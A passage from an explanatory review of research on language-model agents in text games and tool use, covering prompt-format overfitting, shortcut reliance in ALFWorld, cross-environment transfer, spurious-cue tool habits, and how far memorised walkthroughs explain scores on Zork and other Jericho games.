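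$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 10 points each, while the others earn nothing. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task.

GRPO gives every word in an attempt the same advantage, whether or not the word helped. If the model goes to the right cupboard out of habit and ignores the room description, GRPO strengthens that habit.

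### The same game in a different format

In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent can still play when only the format of its prompt changes. They used TextWorld Commonsense, whose games are about tidying a house, and BabyAI-Text, a small grid world with descriptions such as "You see a wall 2 steps forward". They trained several models with PPO for 500,000 steps, using five random seeds for each condition.

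The prompts came in four formats with the same information:

1. The possible commands, the goal, the observation and the inventory appear on separate lines.
2. The same sections appear in a different order.
3. Each section stands between an opening and a closing tag, as in XML.
4. Everything runs together in a paragraph of ordinary English.

Two versions of the language model Flan-T5, with 78 million and 780 million parameters, succeeded in at most 45% of the household games before training and over 90% after training on the first format alone. Their success fell by more than 30% when they got the ordinary paragraph instead. The tagged format caused a similar drop in the grid world. Larger models lost less. Llama 7B fell from 90% to between 72% and 79% in the household games, depending on the format. Aissi and colleagues call this drop in success under other formats "prompt overfitting".

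They also tried training on all four formats, and training on one format with an extra loss. These are the success rates averaged over the four formats:

| Environment and model | Untrained | One format | All four formats | One format, extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, 78M | .28 | .80 | .88 | .94 |
| Household, 780M | .38 | .83 | .87 | .89 |
| Grid world, 78M | .25 | .38 | .49 | .52 |
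| Grid world, 780M | .41 | .63 | .85 | .82 |

The table also shows that the agent learned about the task as well as the layout, since much of its learning carried over to other formats. After training on one format, the smallest model averaged .80 in the household games across all four formats. Even if it was perfect in the training format, it must have averaged at least .73 in the other three, far above the untrained model's .28.

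Aissi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the models' internal vectors for different prompts. The average was about .99 for two different situations in the same format, and between .38 and .54, depending on the model, for the same situation in two formats. They conclude that the models capture the format of a prompt more than its content.

But this clustering probably isn't the main cause of the drop in success. The similarities were almost the same before training, so reinforcement learning did not produce them. They also stayed the same after training on all four formats, which made success much more even across formats. And a similarity of .99 leaves enough difference for an agent to win nine games in ten.

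The extra loss, called a contrastive loss, pulls the vectors for the same situation together. With $z_i(s)$ for the vector of situation $s$ in format $i$, and $s'$ for a different situation, it is

$$C = \max\big(\lVert z_i(s)-z_j(s)\rVert^2 - \lVert z_i(s)-z_i(s')\rVert^2 + 1,\; 0\big)$$

The loss is zero when the squared distance to the same situation in another format is at least 1 less than the squared distance to a different situation in the same format. For example, if these distances are 5 and 1, the loss is 5, and if training changes them to 1 and 3, the loss is 0. The agent still plays only in the first format, and the other formats are used only for this comparison.

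The loss raised the smallest model's similarity across formats from .38 to .81, as expected, since it optimises that similarity. A better test is a fifth format, with renamed and reordered sections, that no agent had been trained on. In the household games, the smallest model succeeded in 92% of attempts with the contrastive loss and in 77% after training on all four formats. The rates were 86% and 80% for the 780M model, and 76% and 66% for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. In the grid world, the loss had no clear advantage over training on all four formats.

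Aissi and colleagues also tested a model on questions related to the household games. When the model had to choose which of several objects would be useful for a chore, such as washing clothes, training on one format left accuracy at 49%, while adding the contrastive loss raised it to 63%. When it had to count objects in a story, accuracy rose from 9% to 13% with one format and to 52% with the contrastive loss. They infer that ordinary training changes the model only superficially, but the questions looked nothing like the game's prompts, so the low scores could be another effect of format rather than a lack of knowledge.

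Models can also come to rely on specific command names. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, renamed the commands in 16 environments but kept the descriptions of what each command does. They tested models trained to imitate a stronger model's transcripts, rather than models trained by reinforcement learning. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one such model scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless symbols. Trained models sometimes kept typing the old names. GPT-3.5, which had not trained on the transcripts, did slightly better with the new names.

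Their results for ALFWorld, the set of household tasks, are more worrying because training looked harmless with the original names, raising Qwen3-8B's score from 46 to 51. With new names, the trained model scored about 37 and the untrained one about 50. Renaming is not always a fair test, since GPT-5 mini fell from 36 to 1 in WebShop when symbols replaced the names, even though it had no such training.

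### Playing with the observations removed

In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) ran a test on language models much like the 2021 hash experiment. They first asked how much observation ALFWorld requires, where a typical task is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. They wrote a script that checks for a bowl in the places where bowls most often were in the training games. Once it finds one, it follows a fixed sequence of commands.

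The script solved all 134 games with unfamiliar rooms, in under ten steps on average. ALFWorld's own expert program solves 90.3%. A version of the script that read only the list of valid actions, without the room descriptions, also solved every game, because "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is on the list only when the bowl is in view.

Chen and Chen then tested trained agents under four conditions. In some, they emptied every observation in the prompt. In others, they added false entries to the list, so that it offered to take the target object at every stop. The strongest agent was Qwen2.5-7B after training with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps. These are the shares of unfamiliar games solved:

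| Observations | Action list | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 18.7% | 91.8% |
| Empty | Normal | 9.7% | 74.6% |
| Normal | False entries | 19.4% | 83.6% |
| Empty | False entries | 8.2% | 23.9% |

The agent could do most of its work with either source of information alone, but very little when both were removed. It reached 74.6% with empty observations, and an agent trained on empty observations could probably do better, since this one had never been given any. The generalisation gap would not reveal that the agent can rely on the list, because the list helps just as much in new rooms.

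As with the hash agent, success without the text doesn't prove that the agent ignores the text when it has it. Chen and Chen therefore also edited single observations and measured how the agent's next action changed. If an edit $e$ makes an action $A_e$ right or wrong, the agent's responsiveness is

$$R_e = \sigma_e\big[\pi(A_e \mid x^e) - \pi(A_e \mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the original prompt, $x^e$ the edited one, and $\sigma_e$ is 1 if the edit should make the action more likely and −1 if less likely. An agent that follows the edit completely scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0.

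The strongest agent scored .50 when only the observation changed and .25 when only the list changed, so it used the observations. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by the same method scored .24 and .44, respectively, so it relied more on the list.

The strongest agent largely ignored reports of failure. When the researchers replaced the reply to a successful action with "Nothing happens", its responsiveness was .03. In other games, they made 30% of its manipulations fail, leaving the game unchanged, and the agent immediately retried the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved 87.3% of these games because it responded to the failure when a later command was unavailable. A false hint about the object's location reduced success more. The agent went to the named place first in every game, and its success rate fell to 64.9%.

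### Training in one environment and testing in another

New rooms in ALFWorld have the same commands, tasks and style of description as the training rooms. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied larger changes by training Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO in one of four environments and testing it in the other three. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, ScienceWorld (laboratory tasks) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, with the position of every object given as text).

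The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so it had little ability there to lose. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other had learned by imitation from transcripts of ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates for the second starting model, averaged over three seeds and the last four saved versions of each run:

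| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Success rose by 36 points on average in the training environment. In the others it fell in all twelve cases, by about 4 points on average. The losses could be larger with the first starting model. Training it in ALFWorld cut its success in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%. (Another table in the paper gives lower WebShop scores after ALFWorld training, 17.8% and 10.8% for the two models.)

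The imitation training seems to have protected performance in the environments it covered. Success in WebShop and ALFWorld fell less with the second starting model than with the first. In Sokoban, which was not in the transcripts, the second model's success fell by about a third, while the first model's rose slightly.

Liu and colleagues looked for properties that make an environment less harmful to train in, and propose two. One is how much information each state contains, which they measure by the average number of characters. The other is planning difficulty, measured by the average number of steps, with failed attempts counted as 50:

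| Environment | Characters per state | Steps | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 points |

Training on ALFWorld, which has the shortest descriptions, did the most harm. WebShop has long descriptions but requires little planning. Realism did not help, since models trained on an abstract box puzzle kept more of their ability in ScienceWorld than models trained on ALFWorld's household tasks.

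Four environments are very few for a claim about two properties, as the researchers acknowledge. The planning measure is also coarse. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld differ by only 1.5 steps, and because failures count as 50 steps, the measure depends on how good the starting model was.

The differences in loss between environments may instead depend on how much the model learned in each one. Training in ALFWorld produced the largest gain there and the largest loss elsewhere, while training in ScienceWorld produced the smallest gain. To check this explanation, Liu and colleagues doubled the training in Sokoban. The gain there rose to 68.4 points, more than in ALFWorld, but the average loss elsewhere rose only from 3.7 to 4.7 points. Longer training in ScienceWorld also raised the loss, from 2.2 to 4.0 points. More training therefore increased the loss elsewhere, but it can't explain all the differences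 between environments.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result with five environments and two sizes of Qwen2.5. In the training environment, scores rose by an average of 51 points for the 3B model and 41 for the 7B model. In the other environments, they rose by an average of only 3.3 and 3.4 points, though most of the individual changes were positive.

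The clearest successful transfer was from SearchQA, where an agent answers questions with a search engine, to WebShop. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The two environments shared a useful skill. In the paper's example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained model searched for the important details.

The worst result came from training in BabyAI, a grid world, which cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the list of valid actions, which BabyAI supplies and WebShop does not in their set-up. That explanation is doubtful, because the 3B model trained with the same list and its WebShop score nearly doubled, from 15.3 to 28.4.

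In a third study, *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO in ALFWorld. The trained agent succeeded in 66.7% of ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms. In WebShop, it succeeded in 5.7% of tasks, compared with 5.2% for the untrained model. But its WebShop score, which gives credit for a partly suitable purchase, fell from 23.1 to 13.2.

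All three studies include training in ALFWorld followed by a test in WebShop:

| Study | Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 8B, trained briefly in WebShop | 34.4 | 15.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 8B, after imitation | 38.3 | 30.5 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 15.3 | 21.9 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.2 | 5.7 |

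The difference in sign may come from the starting models. Both Llama models had already practised in WebShop and could lose what they had learned, while the Qwen models started without any practice there. The studies also used different prompts, and the figures from Xi and colleagues probably include partial credit. Across the studies, large gains in one environment brought small gains, no gains or losses elsewhere.

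Transfer within an environment is much better. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model only on the easier WebShop tasks, and its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The model could also learn several environments in sequence. After training in WebShop, it trained in TextCraft, a game about crafting items, and scored 82.5 there, while its WebShop score barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments one after another did about as well as mixing them. This makes an agent competent in those five environments, but showing whether it had become more general would require testing it in one it had not trained in.

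### Irrelevant text, written reasoning and prediction

If short, predictable descriptions encourage narrow habits, adding irrelevant text might discourage them. Liu and colleagues tried this in half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld they mentioned extra objects, such as a dusty mug near the sink. In WebShop they added advertisements and unsuitable products, and in Sokoban they listed broken crates and sealed doors in places the player could not reach. The task and the correct actions stayed the same.

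Across the two starting models, there are 15 comparisons in environments not used for training. Success was higher with the added text in 11 of them, lower in three and equal in one. With the second starting model, the average improvement was about 4 points after training in WebShop and about 1 point after training in ALFWorld or Sokoban. Success in the training environment changed by at most 4 points in either direction.

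The added text mostly reduced the damage without producing new ability. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the agent still did worse than its starting model. The exception was the agent trained in WebShop with added text, whose success rate in ALFWorld rose from 21.9% to 25.8%.

Liu and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that richer states cause better generalisation. But the clutter was also random, so the same situation appeared with different text each time, and an agent could no longer rely on recognising exact passages. The paper does not include a control with the same irrelevant sentences in every attempt, which would make the states longer without varying the text.

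They also compared agents that reasoned in writing before each command with agents that wrote only the command. After ALFWorld training, the second starting model succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without. Across all the pairs of environments with both results, success was lower without reasoning in 13 of 17. (The paper's summary describes some drops as more than 200%, which is impossible for a success rate.)

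Reasoning did not consistently give better results in the training environment. In Sokoban, the second starting model improved by 61 points without reasoning and 36 points with it, although the version without reasoning did worse in all three other environments.

The comparison doesn't establish that reasoning during training preserves ability, because the agents trained without reasoning were also tested without it. An untrained model might lose just as much ability when tested without reasoning, but the paper doesn't report results for one.

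A model trained by reinforcement learning can also come to write nearly the same reasoning whatever it observes, a failure that *RAGEN-2* (2026) describes as template collapse. The paper measures this by the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ between the prompt $X$ and the reasoning $Z$, which is zero if the reasoning does not depend on the prompt. Reasoning with varied wording can still have this failure. For example, a model might choose at random among a dozen phrasings of "I should check the cabinets first", which would look like thought but carry no information about the room.

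Lu and colleagues tried to make the model take into account the consequences of its actions by training it to predict the next observation as well as choose commands, using the same attempts for both. The prediction task is the reverse of Yao and colleagues' inverse-dynamics task.

Predicting every word turned out to be harmful, because observations contain product codes and other details that nobody could predict. With the standard loss for language models, success in WebShop fell from 60.6% to 57.2%. The researchers instead used

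$$\ell = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if } p \le 0.2 \\ 0 & \text{if } p > 0.2 \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next word or word fragment. This loss puts less pressure on the model to learn fragments it finds nearly impossible, and ignores those it already predicts reasonably well. Success in WebShop rose to 68.6%, and success in ALFWorld rose from 70.0% to 77.9%. When they paired actions with the wrong observations, most of the gain disappeared, so the model had benefited from learning what its actions do.

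After ALFWorld training, the extra task raised success from 66.7% to 76.3% in unfamiliar rooms and from 5.7% to 10.8% in WebShop. The WebShop result is still poor, since the same model reached 11.3% without any training when prompted instead to alternate between reasoning and acting.

Other work from 2026 reports more encouraging results outside the training environment. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents on articles about fictional worlds, which a program generated from rules. The agents had to combine facts from several articles to answer a question. The facts were useless outside the fictional worlds, but the agents improved on benchmarks with real articles, often more than agents trained on real data. Training on questions that needed more steps helped most. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on sequences of tasks and also reports some improvement in domains left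 out of training.

A plausible explanation for the transfer from SearchQA to WebShop and from fictional to real articles is that the training rewarded finding and combining information, a procedure the new tasks also required. ALFWorld can reward searching the cupboards in a fixed order, which does not help an agent shop online.

### Adding and removing a meaningless cue

A low score in a new environment is hard to interpret, because the agent may have relied on a shortcut or may lack a skill that the new environment requires. *Spurious Tool Use* avoids this ambiguity by changing one irrelevant detail and keeping the task the same. The paper studies tool use rather than games, but its method would also work in games.

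The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code. In one experiment, they put the tag "[WEB_INDEX_742]" in front of every factual question but none of the maths problems. The tag contained no information about the answer, but it appeared only on questions where searching was useful.

After training, they gave the model maths problems with and without the tag, and measured

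$$\Delta = P(\text{search} \mid \text{with tag}) - P(\text{search} \mid \text{without tag})$$

The problem is the same in both cases, so a large difference must come from the tag. These are the results on a set of school maths problems that had not been part of the training:

| Model | Search rate with tag | Without tag | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1 points |
| Trained without the tag | 1.5% | 0.1% | 1.4 points |
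| Trained with the tag | 40.1% | 0.9% | 39.2 points |
| Trained with the tag and a penalty | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0 points |

The model trained with the tag answered 83.0% of the problems correctly when the tag was present and 84.4% when it was absent. Checking only the answers would have missed the habit, because the model could run a pointless search and still solve the problem. The effect of a different cue, an instruction about the format of the answer, was easier to notice because it lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%.

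In the reverse experiment, the researchers attached code-related cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems and tested whether these cues made the model run Python on factual questions. The effect was never much larger than in a model trained without the cues. They suggest that a shortcut formed only for the other tool because the model had learned to use that one well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the maths problems hardly changed.

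The cue's meaning could also explain the difference, so the researchers swapped the cues. Code-related cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, although the model learned to search just as before. Search-related cues on maths problems did not affect the use of Python. A strong shortcut apparently needed both a tool the model had mastered and a cue whose meaning suited that tool.

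A label's wording makes no difference to the hash agent, but this model was more easily misled by a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, so its knowledge of English made the shortcut stronger. The evidence is limited because each condition had one training run of only 30 steps. The experiment also covered only two tools, so the claim about competence is based on one that the model learned to use and one that it didn't.

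The remedy was a penalty for each unnecessary tool call. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question and the call and judged whether a competent model would have needed the tool. With $n$ for the number of unnecessary calls, the reward became

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5\,n$$

A correct answer was worth 1 point, so one needless search halved the reward and two reduced it to zero. Needless searches on maths problems almost disappeared, and accuracy did not fall.

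The penalty worked because the researchers knew which decision to check and had a judge that could check it. They report its effect only on maths problems, where the right number of searches is nearly always zero. A model that had stopped searching would have done equally well on that measure, so a full test would also need questions that require a search.

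## Language models that already know the walkthrough

The agents in the earlier experiments learned their shortcuts by playing. A general language model may have one before its first move, because walkthroughs, hint books and transcripts for the best-known text games have been online for decades, and companies train their models on much of the internet. Such a model doesn't need rewards or thousands of episodes of search to find a route through *Zork I*.

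Testing a general model on a game it never practised avoids the problem of training and testing on the same game only if the model's training text didn't contain the solution. The training text almost certainly did contain the solution to *Zork I*.

### Results from late 2026

Cui and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the 54 Jericho games in TALES, five times per game, with the highest reasoning setting and up to 500 steps. They blocked the commands for saving, restoring and undoing, and the prompt did not mention the number of steps. For comparison, they replayed a walkthrough of each game. These are the average shares of the available points:

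| Steps | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Walkthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.9% | 20.0% | 58.2% |
| 500 | 66.9% | 57.0% | 95.8% |

TALES has no results for newer models. The walkthrough's score is useful for comparison, but models can exceed it. Within 100 steps of *Zork I*, an older model, Claude Opus 5, earned 32.2% of the points, while the walkthrough earned 29.1%.

Game length matters a great deal. In 21 of the games, the walkthrough gets as far as it ever will within 100 steps. GPT-6 Astra averaged 98% on those games when it had 500 steps, and 47% on the other 33. The averages also hide some odd results for single games (all at 500 steps):

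| Game | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Walkthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 85.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Advent | 89.1% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Lost Pig | 100% | 91.4% | 85.7% |
| Zork II | 56.9% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Inhumane | 20.0% | 22.2% | 100% |
| Spellbreaker | 11.7% | 11.7% | 100% |
| Sorcerer | 10.0% | 11.0% | 100% |
| Curses | 7.3% | 4.3% | 47.5% |

On *Inhumane*, both models did slightly worse than the 2021 hash agent, which averaged about 24% without seeing any of the text. The comparison is unfair to the language models because the hash agent had 100,000 steps of practice and the valid-action list, but their failure on this game is still surprising.

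### Signs of recall

GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary for its first step in *Zork I* included the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough". Cui and colleagues had found a weaker sign of prior knowledge in an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning mentioned a grue when the sword glowed, although the game had not yet used the word. Many people who have never played *Zork* know that it has grues, however, so the mention doesn't show that the model knew the solution.

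The scores are better evidence than either remark. Claude Opus 5.5 earned every point in *Zork I* in all five runs. The walkthrough takes between 300 and 400 steps to do this, which leaves perhaps 200 to spare. A new player has to find the treasures, map a maze and survive a thief. In the small test with human players described earlier, half died at about 40 points. It is hard to see how anyone could finish the game that quickly while exploring all of it for the first time.

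Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6 Astra by ten points on average and beats it in only ten games. Those ten include *Zork I*, *Advent* (a version of *Colossal Cave Adventure*) and *Adventureland*, which are among the oldest text games. Opus 5.5 may have memorized these games better than GPT-6 Astra did.

### Knowledge or recovery?

Cui and colleagues doubt that GPT-6 Astra outperforms earlier models mainly because it knows more. Earlier models also began remembered sequences, but they tended to get stuck in unproductive loops after a death, a reset or some other surprise. Claude 3.5 Haiku once typed "pray" for 36 steps in *Zork I*. GPT-6 Astra recovers and follows the sequence to its end.

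The older results on *Zork I* fit this account. Cui and colleagues gave three strong earlier-generation models 1,000 steps each. OpenAI's o3 reached 20.9% of the points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 15.3% with written reasoning and 16.9% without. The walkthrough gets further in 100 steps than any of them did in 1,000.

How much of the score does each factor explain? The question may not have an answer in percentages, because the two multiply. Suppose a solution has $n$ steps, the model remembers each one correctly with probability $p$, and it gets back on track after a mistake with probability $r$. If any mistake it cannot repair ends its progress, the chance of finishing is

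$$\big(1-(1-p)(1-r)\big)^n$$

This example uses $n = 350$, and the other numbers are invented. A model that remembers 99% of the steps and never recovers from a mistake finishes about 3% of the time. If it recovers from nine mistakes in ten, it finishes 70% of the time. A model that recovers equally well but remembers only 90% of the steps also finishes about 3% of the time. When one ability is already good, a small improvement in the other can raise the score a lot, so we can't tell from a large jump between two generations of models which ability improved.

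There is little direct evidence that newer models recover better from errors. Cui and colleagues count how often a model repeats failed commands or refers to things that are not there, which measures errors more than recovery from them. In the first 100 steps, GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.1 such failures per Jericho game, compared with 7.7 to 11.6 for the leading earlier models. Opus 5.5 averaged 8.2, within the earlier models' range.

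A more suitable measure in the paper is how often a run stalls for at least 15 steps and then improves before step 100. Across seven earlier models, it predicted very well which ones would gain from extra steps. Nobody seems to have published it for GPT-6 Astra. Cui and colleagues also did not ask old and new models to write out the walkthrough and check which remembered more of it. The recovery explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on reading transcripts.

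### Why many games stay unfinished

GPT-6 Astra did not reach the maximum score in any of its five runs on 29 of the 54 games. The 500-step limit can explain only some of these failures, because the walkthrough reaches the maximum within 500 steps in 21 of the 29 games. In five of the other eight, the walkthrough takes more than 500 steps, and in the remaining three it ends just short of the maximum.

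In *Spellbreaker*, GPT-6 Astra scored 11.7% after 500 steps, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average after 100. In *Sorcerer*, it scored 10%, the same as Claude Opus 5's average after 100. A player following the walkthrough passes each of these scores within the first 50 steps. So a much stronger model with five times as many steps got stuck at about the same early point, which suggests that each game has a particular obstacle that the models have not overcome through memory or reasoning.

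In a rough test that treats Infocom's games as the famous ones, fame made almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra's scores. If patchy memory, the obvious explanation, were right, models should do better on more famous games. Phan and colleagues list 25 Infocom games in TextQuests, and 17 of those are also in TALES, all too long for a walkthrough to finish in 100 steps. GPT-6 Astra averaged 51% on these 17 and 43% on the 16 other TALES games that are this long. But some of those 16 are extremely long, and as a share of what the walkthrough earns in 500 steps, the averages are 52% and 50%. Solutions to the other games are also online, so this doesn't rule out recall in either group.

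### A study that tried to set memory aside

Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, tested chatbots on *Zork I* in early 2026 and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. He tested versions of Claude 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, running each combination of model and prompt five times for at most 500 moves. (The paper gives a total of 40 runs, but six model settings and two prompts would make 60.) On average, the models earned less than 10% of the 350 points. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, earned about 75. Neither a long prompt based on the game's manual nor extended reasoning helped.

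A walkthrough could have been in the training data, and both prompts named the game, so leaving solutions out of the prompts doesn't establish Gerrits's claim that the set-up tests problem-solving and not memorisation. One of the study's own examples suggests recall. In the maze, Claude stated in its reasoning that the maze "has a specific solution", and then proposed dropping objects to mark the way. It seems to have remembered that a solution existed but not what it was. In one run, Claude dropped the lantern to mark its path and later had no light when it needed it.

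The paper's second argument is that such low scores suggest little or no contamination. This argument is stronger than the first, since a model that could recite and carry out the walkthrough would have scored higher. But a model can know much of a solution and still fail to use it, as the loops in the TALES transcripts suggest. The study also ended a run when the player died, so it could not test whether a model would recover from a death.

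Gerrits also suspected that larger models or more data would not remove these limits. Within the year, Claude Opus 5.5 finished *Zork I* in all five attempts. That result refutes the forecast about scores, but it is weaker evidence about problem-solving, because the newer model may have succeeded by using a remembered solution well.

### Asking models to recite the script

Asking a model what it knows is a more direct way to look for contamination. For *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of 34 graphical adventure games, researchers asked models one to three questions about each of five games, and people compared the answers with the walkthroughs.

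*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) turned this idea into a number. One of its games is *Ace Attorney*, a text-heavy courtroom drama in which the player catches witnesses in contradictions. The researchers asked 11 models to write out the evidence list and the cross-examinations for the first two cases. They then used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns texts into vectors, to measure the cosine similarity between each answer and the real script. The real scripts of the two cases have a similarity of 0.60 to each other, so about 0.6 is what a text earns merely for sounding like *Ace Attorney*. These are some of the results:

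| Model | Similarity, first case | Similarity, second case | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.82 | 6 |
| o1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 26 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0 |

Across all 11 models, the correlation between total similarity and game score was 0.77. For *Super Mario Bros.*, the same method gave no evidence that the models had memorised level layouts. Their descriptions of the first level were less similar to the real one than the descriptions of the first two levels are to each other.

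The correlation for *Ace Attorney* does not prove that recall caused the high scores. Stronger models tend to remember more and reason better, so recall and scores would rise together even if recall did not help. o1 scored more than four times as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two models recited about equally well.

The researchers therefore altered the game. They replaced names with labels such as "Lawyer 1", paraphrased the background and the key contradictions, told the models to forget what they knew, and required an explanation for every move. The correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62 in the six models they retested, though they report that it disappeared. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so 0.62 is consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. The drop in each model's own score would be more useful than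 the correlation between models. The researchers also made all four changes at once, so the test can't show which ones made the difference.

### Changing the facts of *Zork*

*zork-bench* (Aiken, 2026) describes software that can alter *Zork* in a similar way. In the altered version, the jewelled egg in the tree becomes a pot of gold under a mushroom. Aiken's example of recall is a model that types "echo" as soon as it enters the Loud Room. Aiken promised results from the altered game in a later post, but none seem to have appeared.

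Renaming the treasures in *Zork* would catch a model that types "take egg" where there is no egg, but a model that recognises the game under its new names could still follow the old route. Moving the rooms would make that route fail. Changing the solution to a puzzle would be a stronger test still, provided that the text contains a clue to the new solution. If a sign in the Loud Room said that only a whisper could calm the room, a model that still typed "echo" would be relying on memory. There seems to be no published test of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 on a Jericho game altered in these ways.

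### Games that nobody has seen before

A newly written game removes the need to guess what a model remembers. The blogger derekjames built one with ten rooms, described in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*. The player must turn a crank in one room to rotate another room, so that its two openings line up with the doorways around it. Models up to Claude Opus 4.8 failed to understand this, even with a stored map, a memory and instructions to form and test hypotheses. They usually assumed the crank changed the exits of the room they were in, though some got through by luck.

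A later post on the forum LessWrong, *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, reports success on a home-made game that earlier systems could not solve. One game is a small sample, but a model cannot have read a walkthrough that was never published, so at least some of the recent progress must be skill.

Cui and colleagues got a similar result when they ran GPT-6 Astra on *Break-In*, a less documented game outside TALES, with the built-in hints switched off. In the game, a cockerel guards a chicken coop, and the player can find a red hat. At step 177, the model's reasoning connected the hat with a rooster's red comb. The model put the hat on at step 217, and the cockerel let it in at step 231. Text games are supposed to test this kind of inference, but this is one puzzle in one run, and the game may still have been in the training data.

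These successes also count against a claim in NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* that language models' success on famous games often depends on elaborate, game-specific software. TALES gives models almost no such help, and GPT-6 Astra still earned two-thirds of the points. The article also argues that language models do surprisingly badly on unfamiliar games, and it is unknown whether GPT-6 Astra would score anywhere near two-thirds on 54 unfamiliar games of the same length. Cui and colleagues leave newly written games to future work.

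An easier option is to use an obscure game. Epoch AI chose *Earthborne Rangers* for a benchmark partly because models were unlikely to know it from training. But every published transcript makes a game less obscure, as Cui and colleagues point out, and they have released their models' runs, including the 500-step ones. For commercially licensed games they publish only the commands, random seeds and scores, but the commands from any run that finishes *Zork I* are still a walkthrough.

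They suggest having one model write new games and another play them, with a person checking each game in between. The person would have to check that the game works and that its puzzles aren't too familiar to the playing model. Two models trained on the same old adventures might tend to produce similar puzzle solutions, so the player could guess an answer that a newcomer would have to work out.

### What people can add

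Human players are useful here mainly as a control. An altered game may be harder in its own right, so a model's score could fall for reasons unrelated to memory. People who have never played either version can show how much harder it is. With $M$ for the model's score, $H$ for the newcomers' average and subscripts for the original and altered versions, the loss that points to recall is

$$(M_{\text{orig}} - M_{\text{alt}}) - (H_{\text{orig}} - H_{\text{alt}})$$

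If a model scores 80% on the original game and 50% on the altered version, while one group of newcomers scores 60% on the original and another scores 50% on the altered version, difficulty would explain 10 of the model's 30 lost points. The other 20 would need another explanation. This comparison requires a game short enough for newcomers to score well above zero, which rules out *Zork I* if they play in a single sitting.

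No one appears to have run this comparison. Gerrits did not test human players. Aiken gave newcomers an hour with *Zork* at a programming retreat, and they got about as far as most of the models, but not as far as Claude Sonnet. This is more an anecdote than a baseline, because the post gives no scores for the newcomers and the models had up to 500 turns.

Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, compared people with language agents more carefully, but on three board-style games: Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and a game about trapping a cat. They measured whether players learned to avoid moves that look good at first but turn out badly, such as flipping the most discs in Othello. People improved fairly steadily over repeated games, while the agents' gains were noisy and often did not last.

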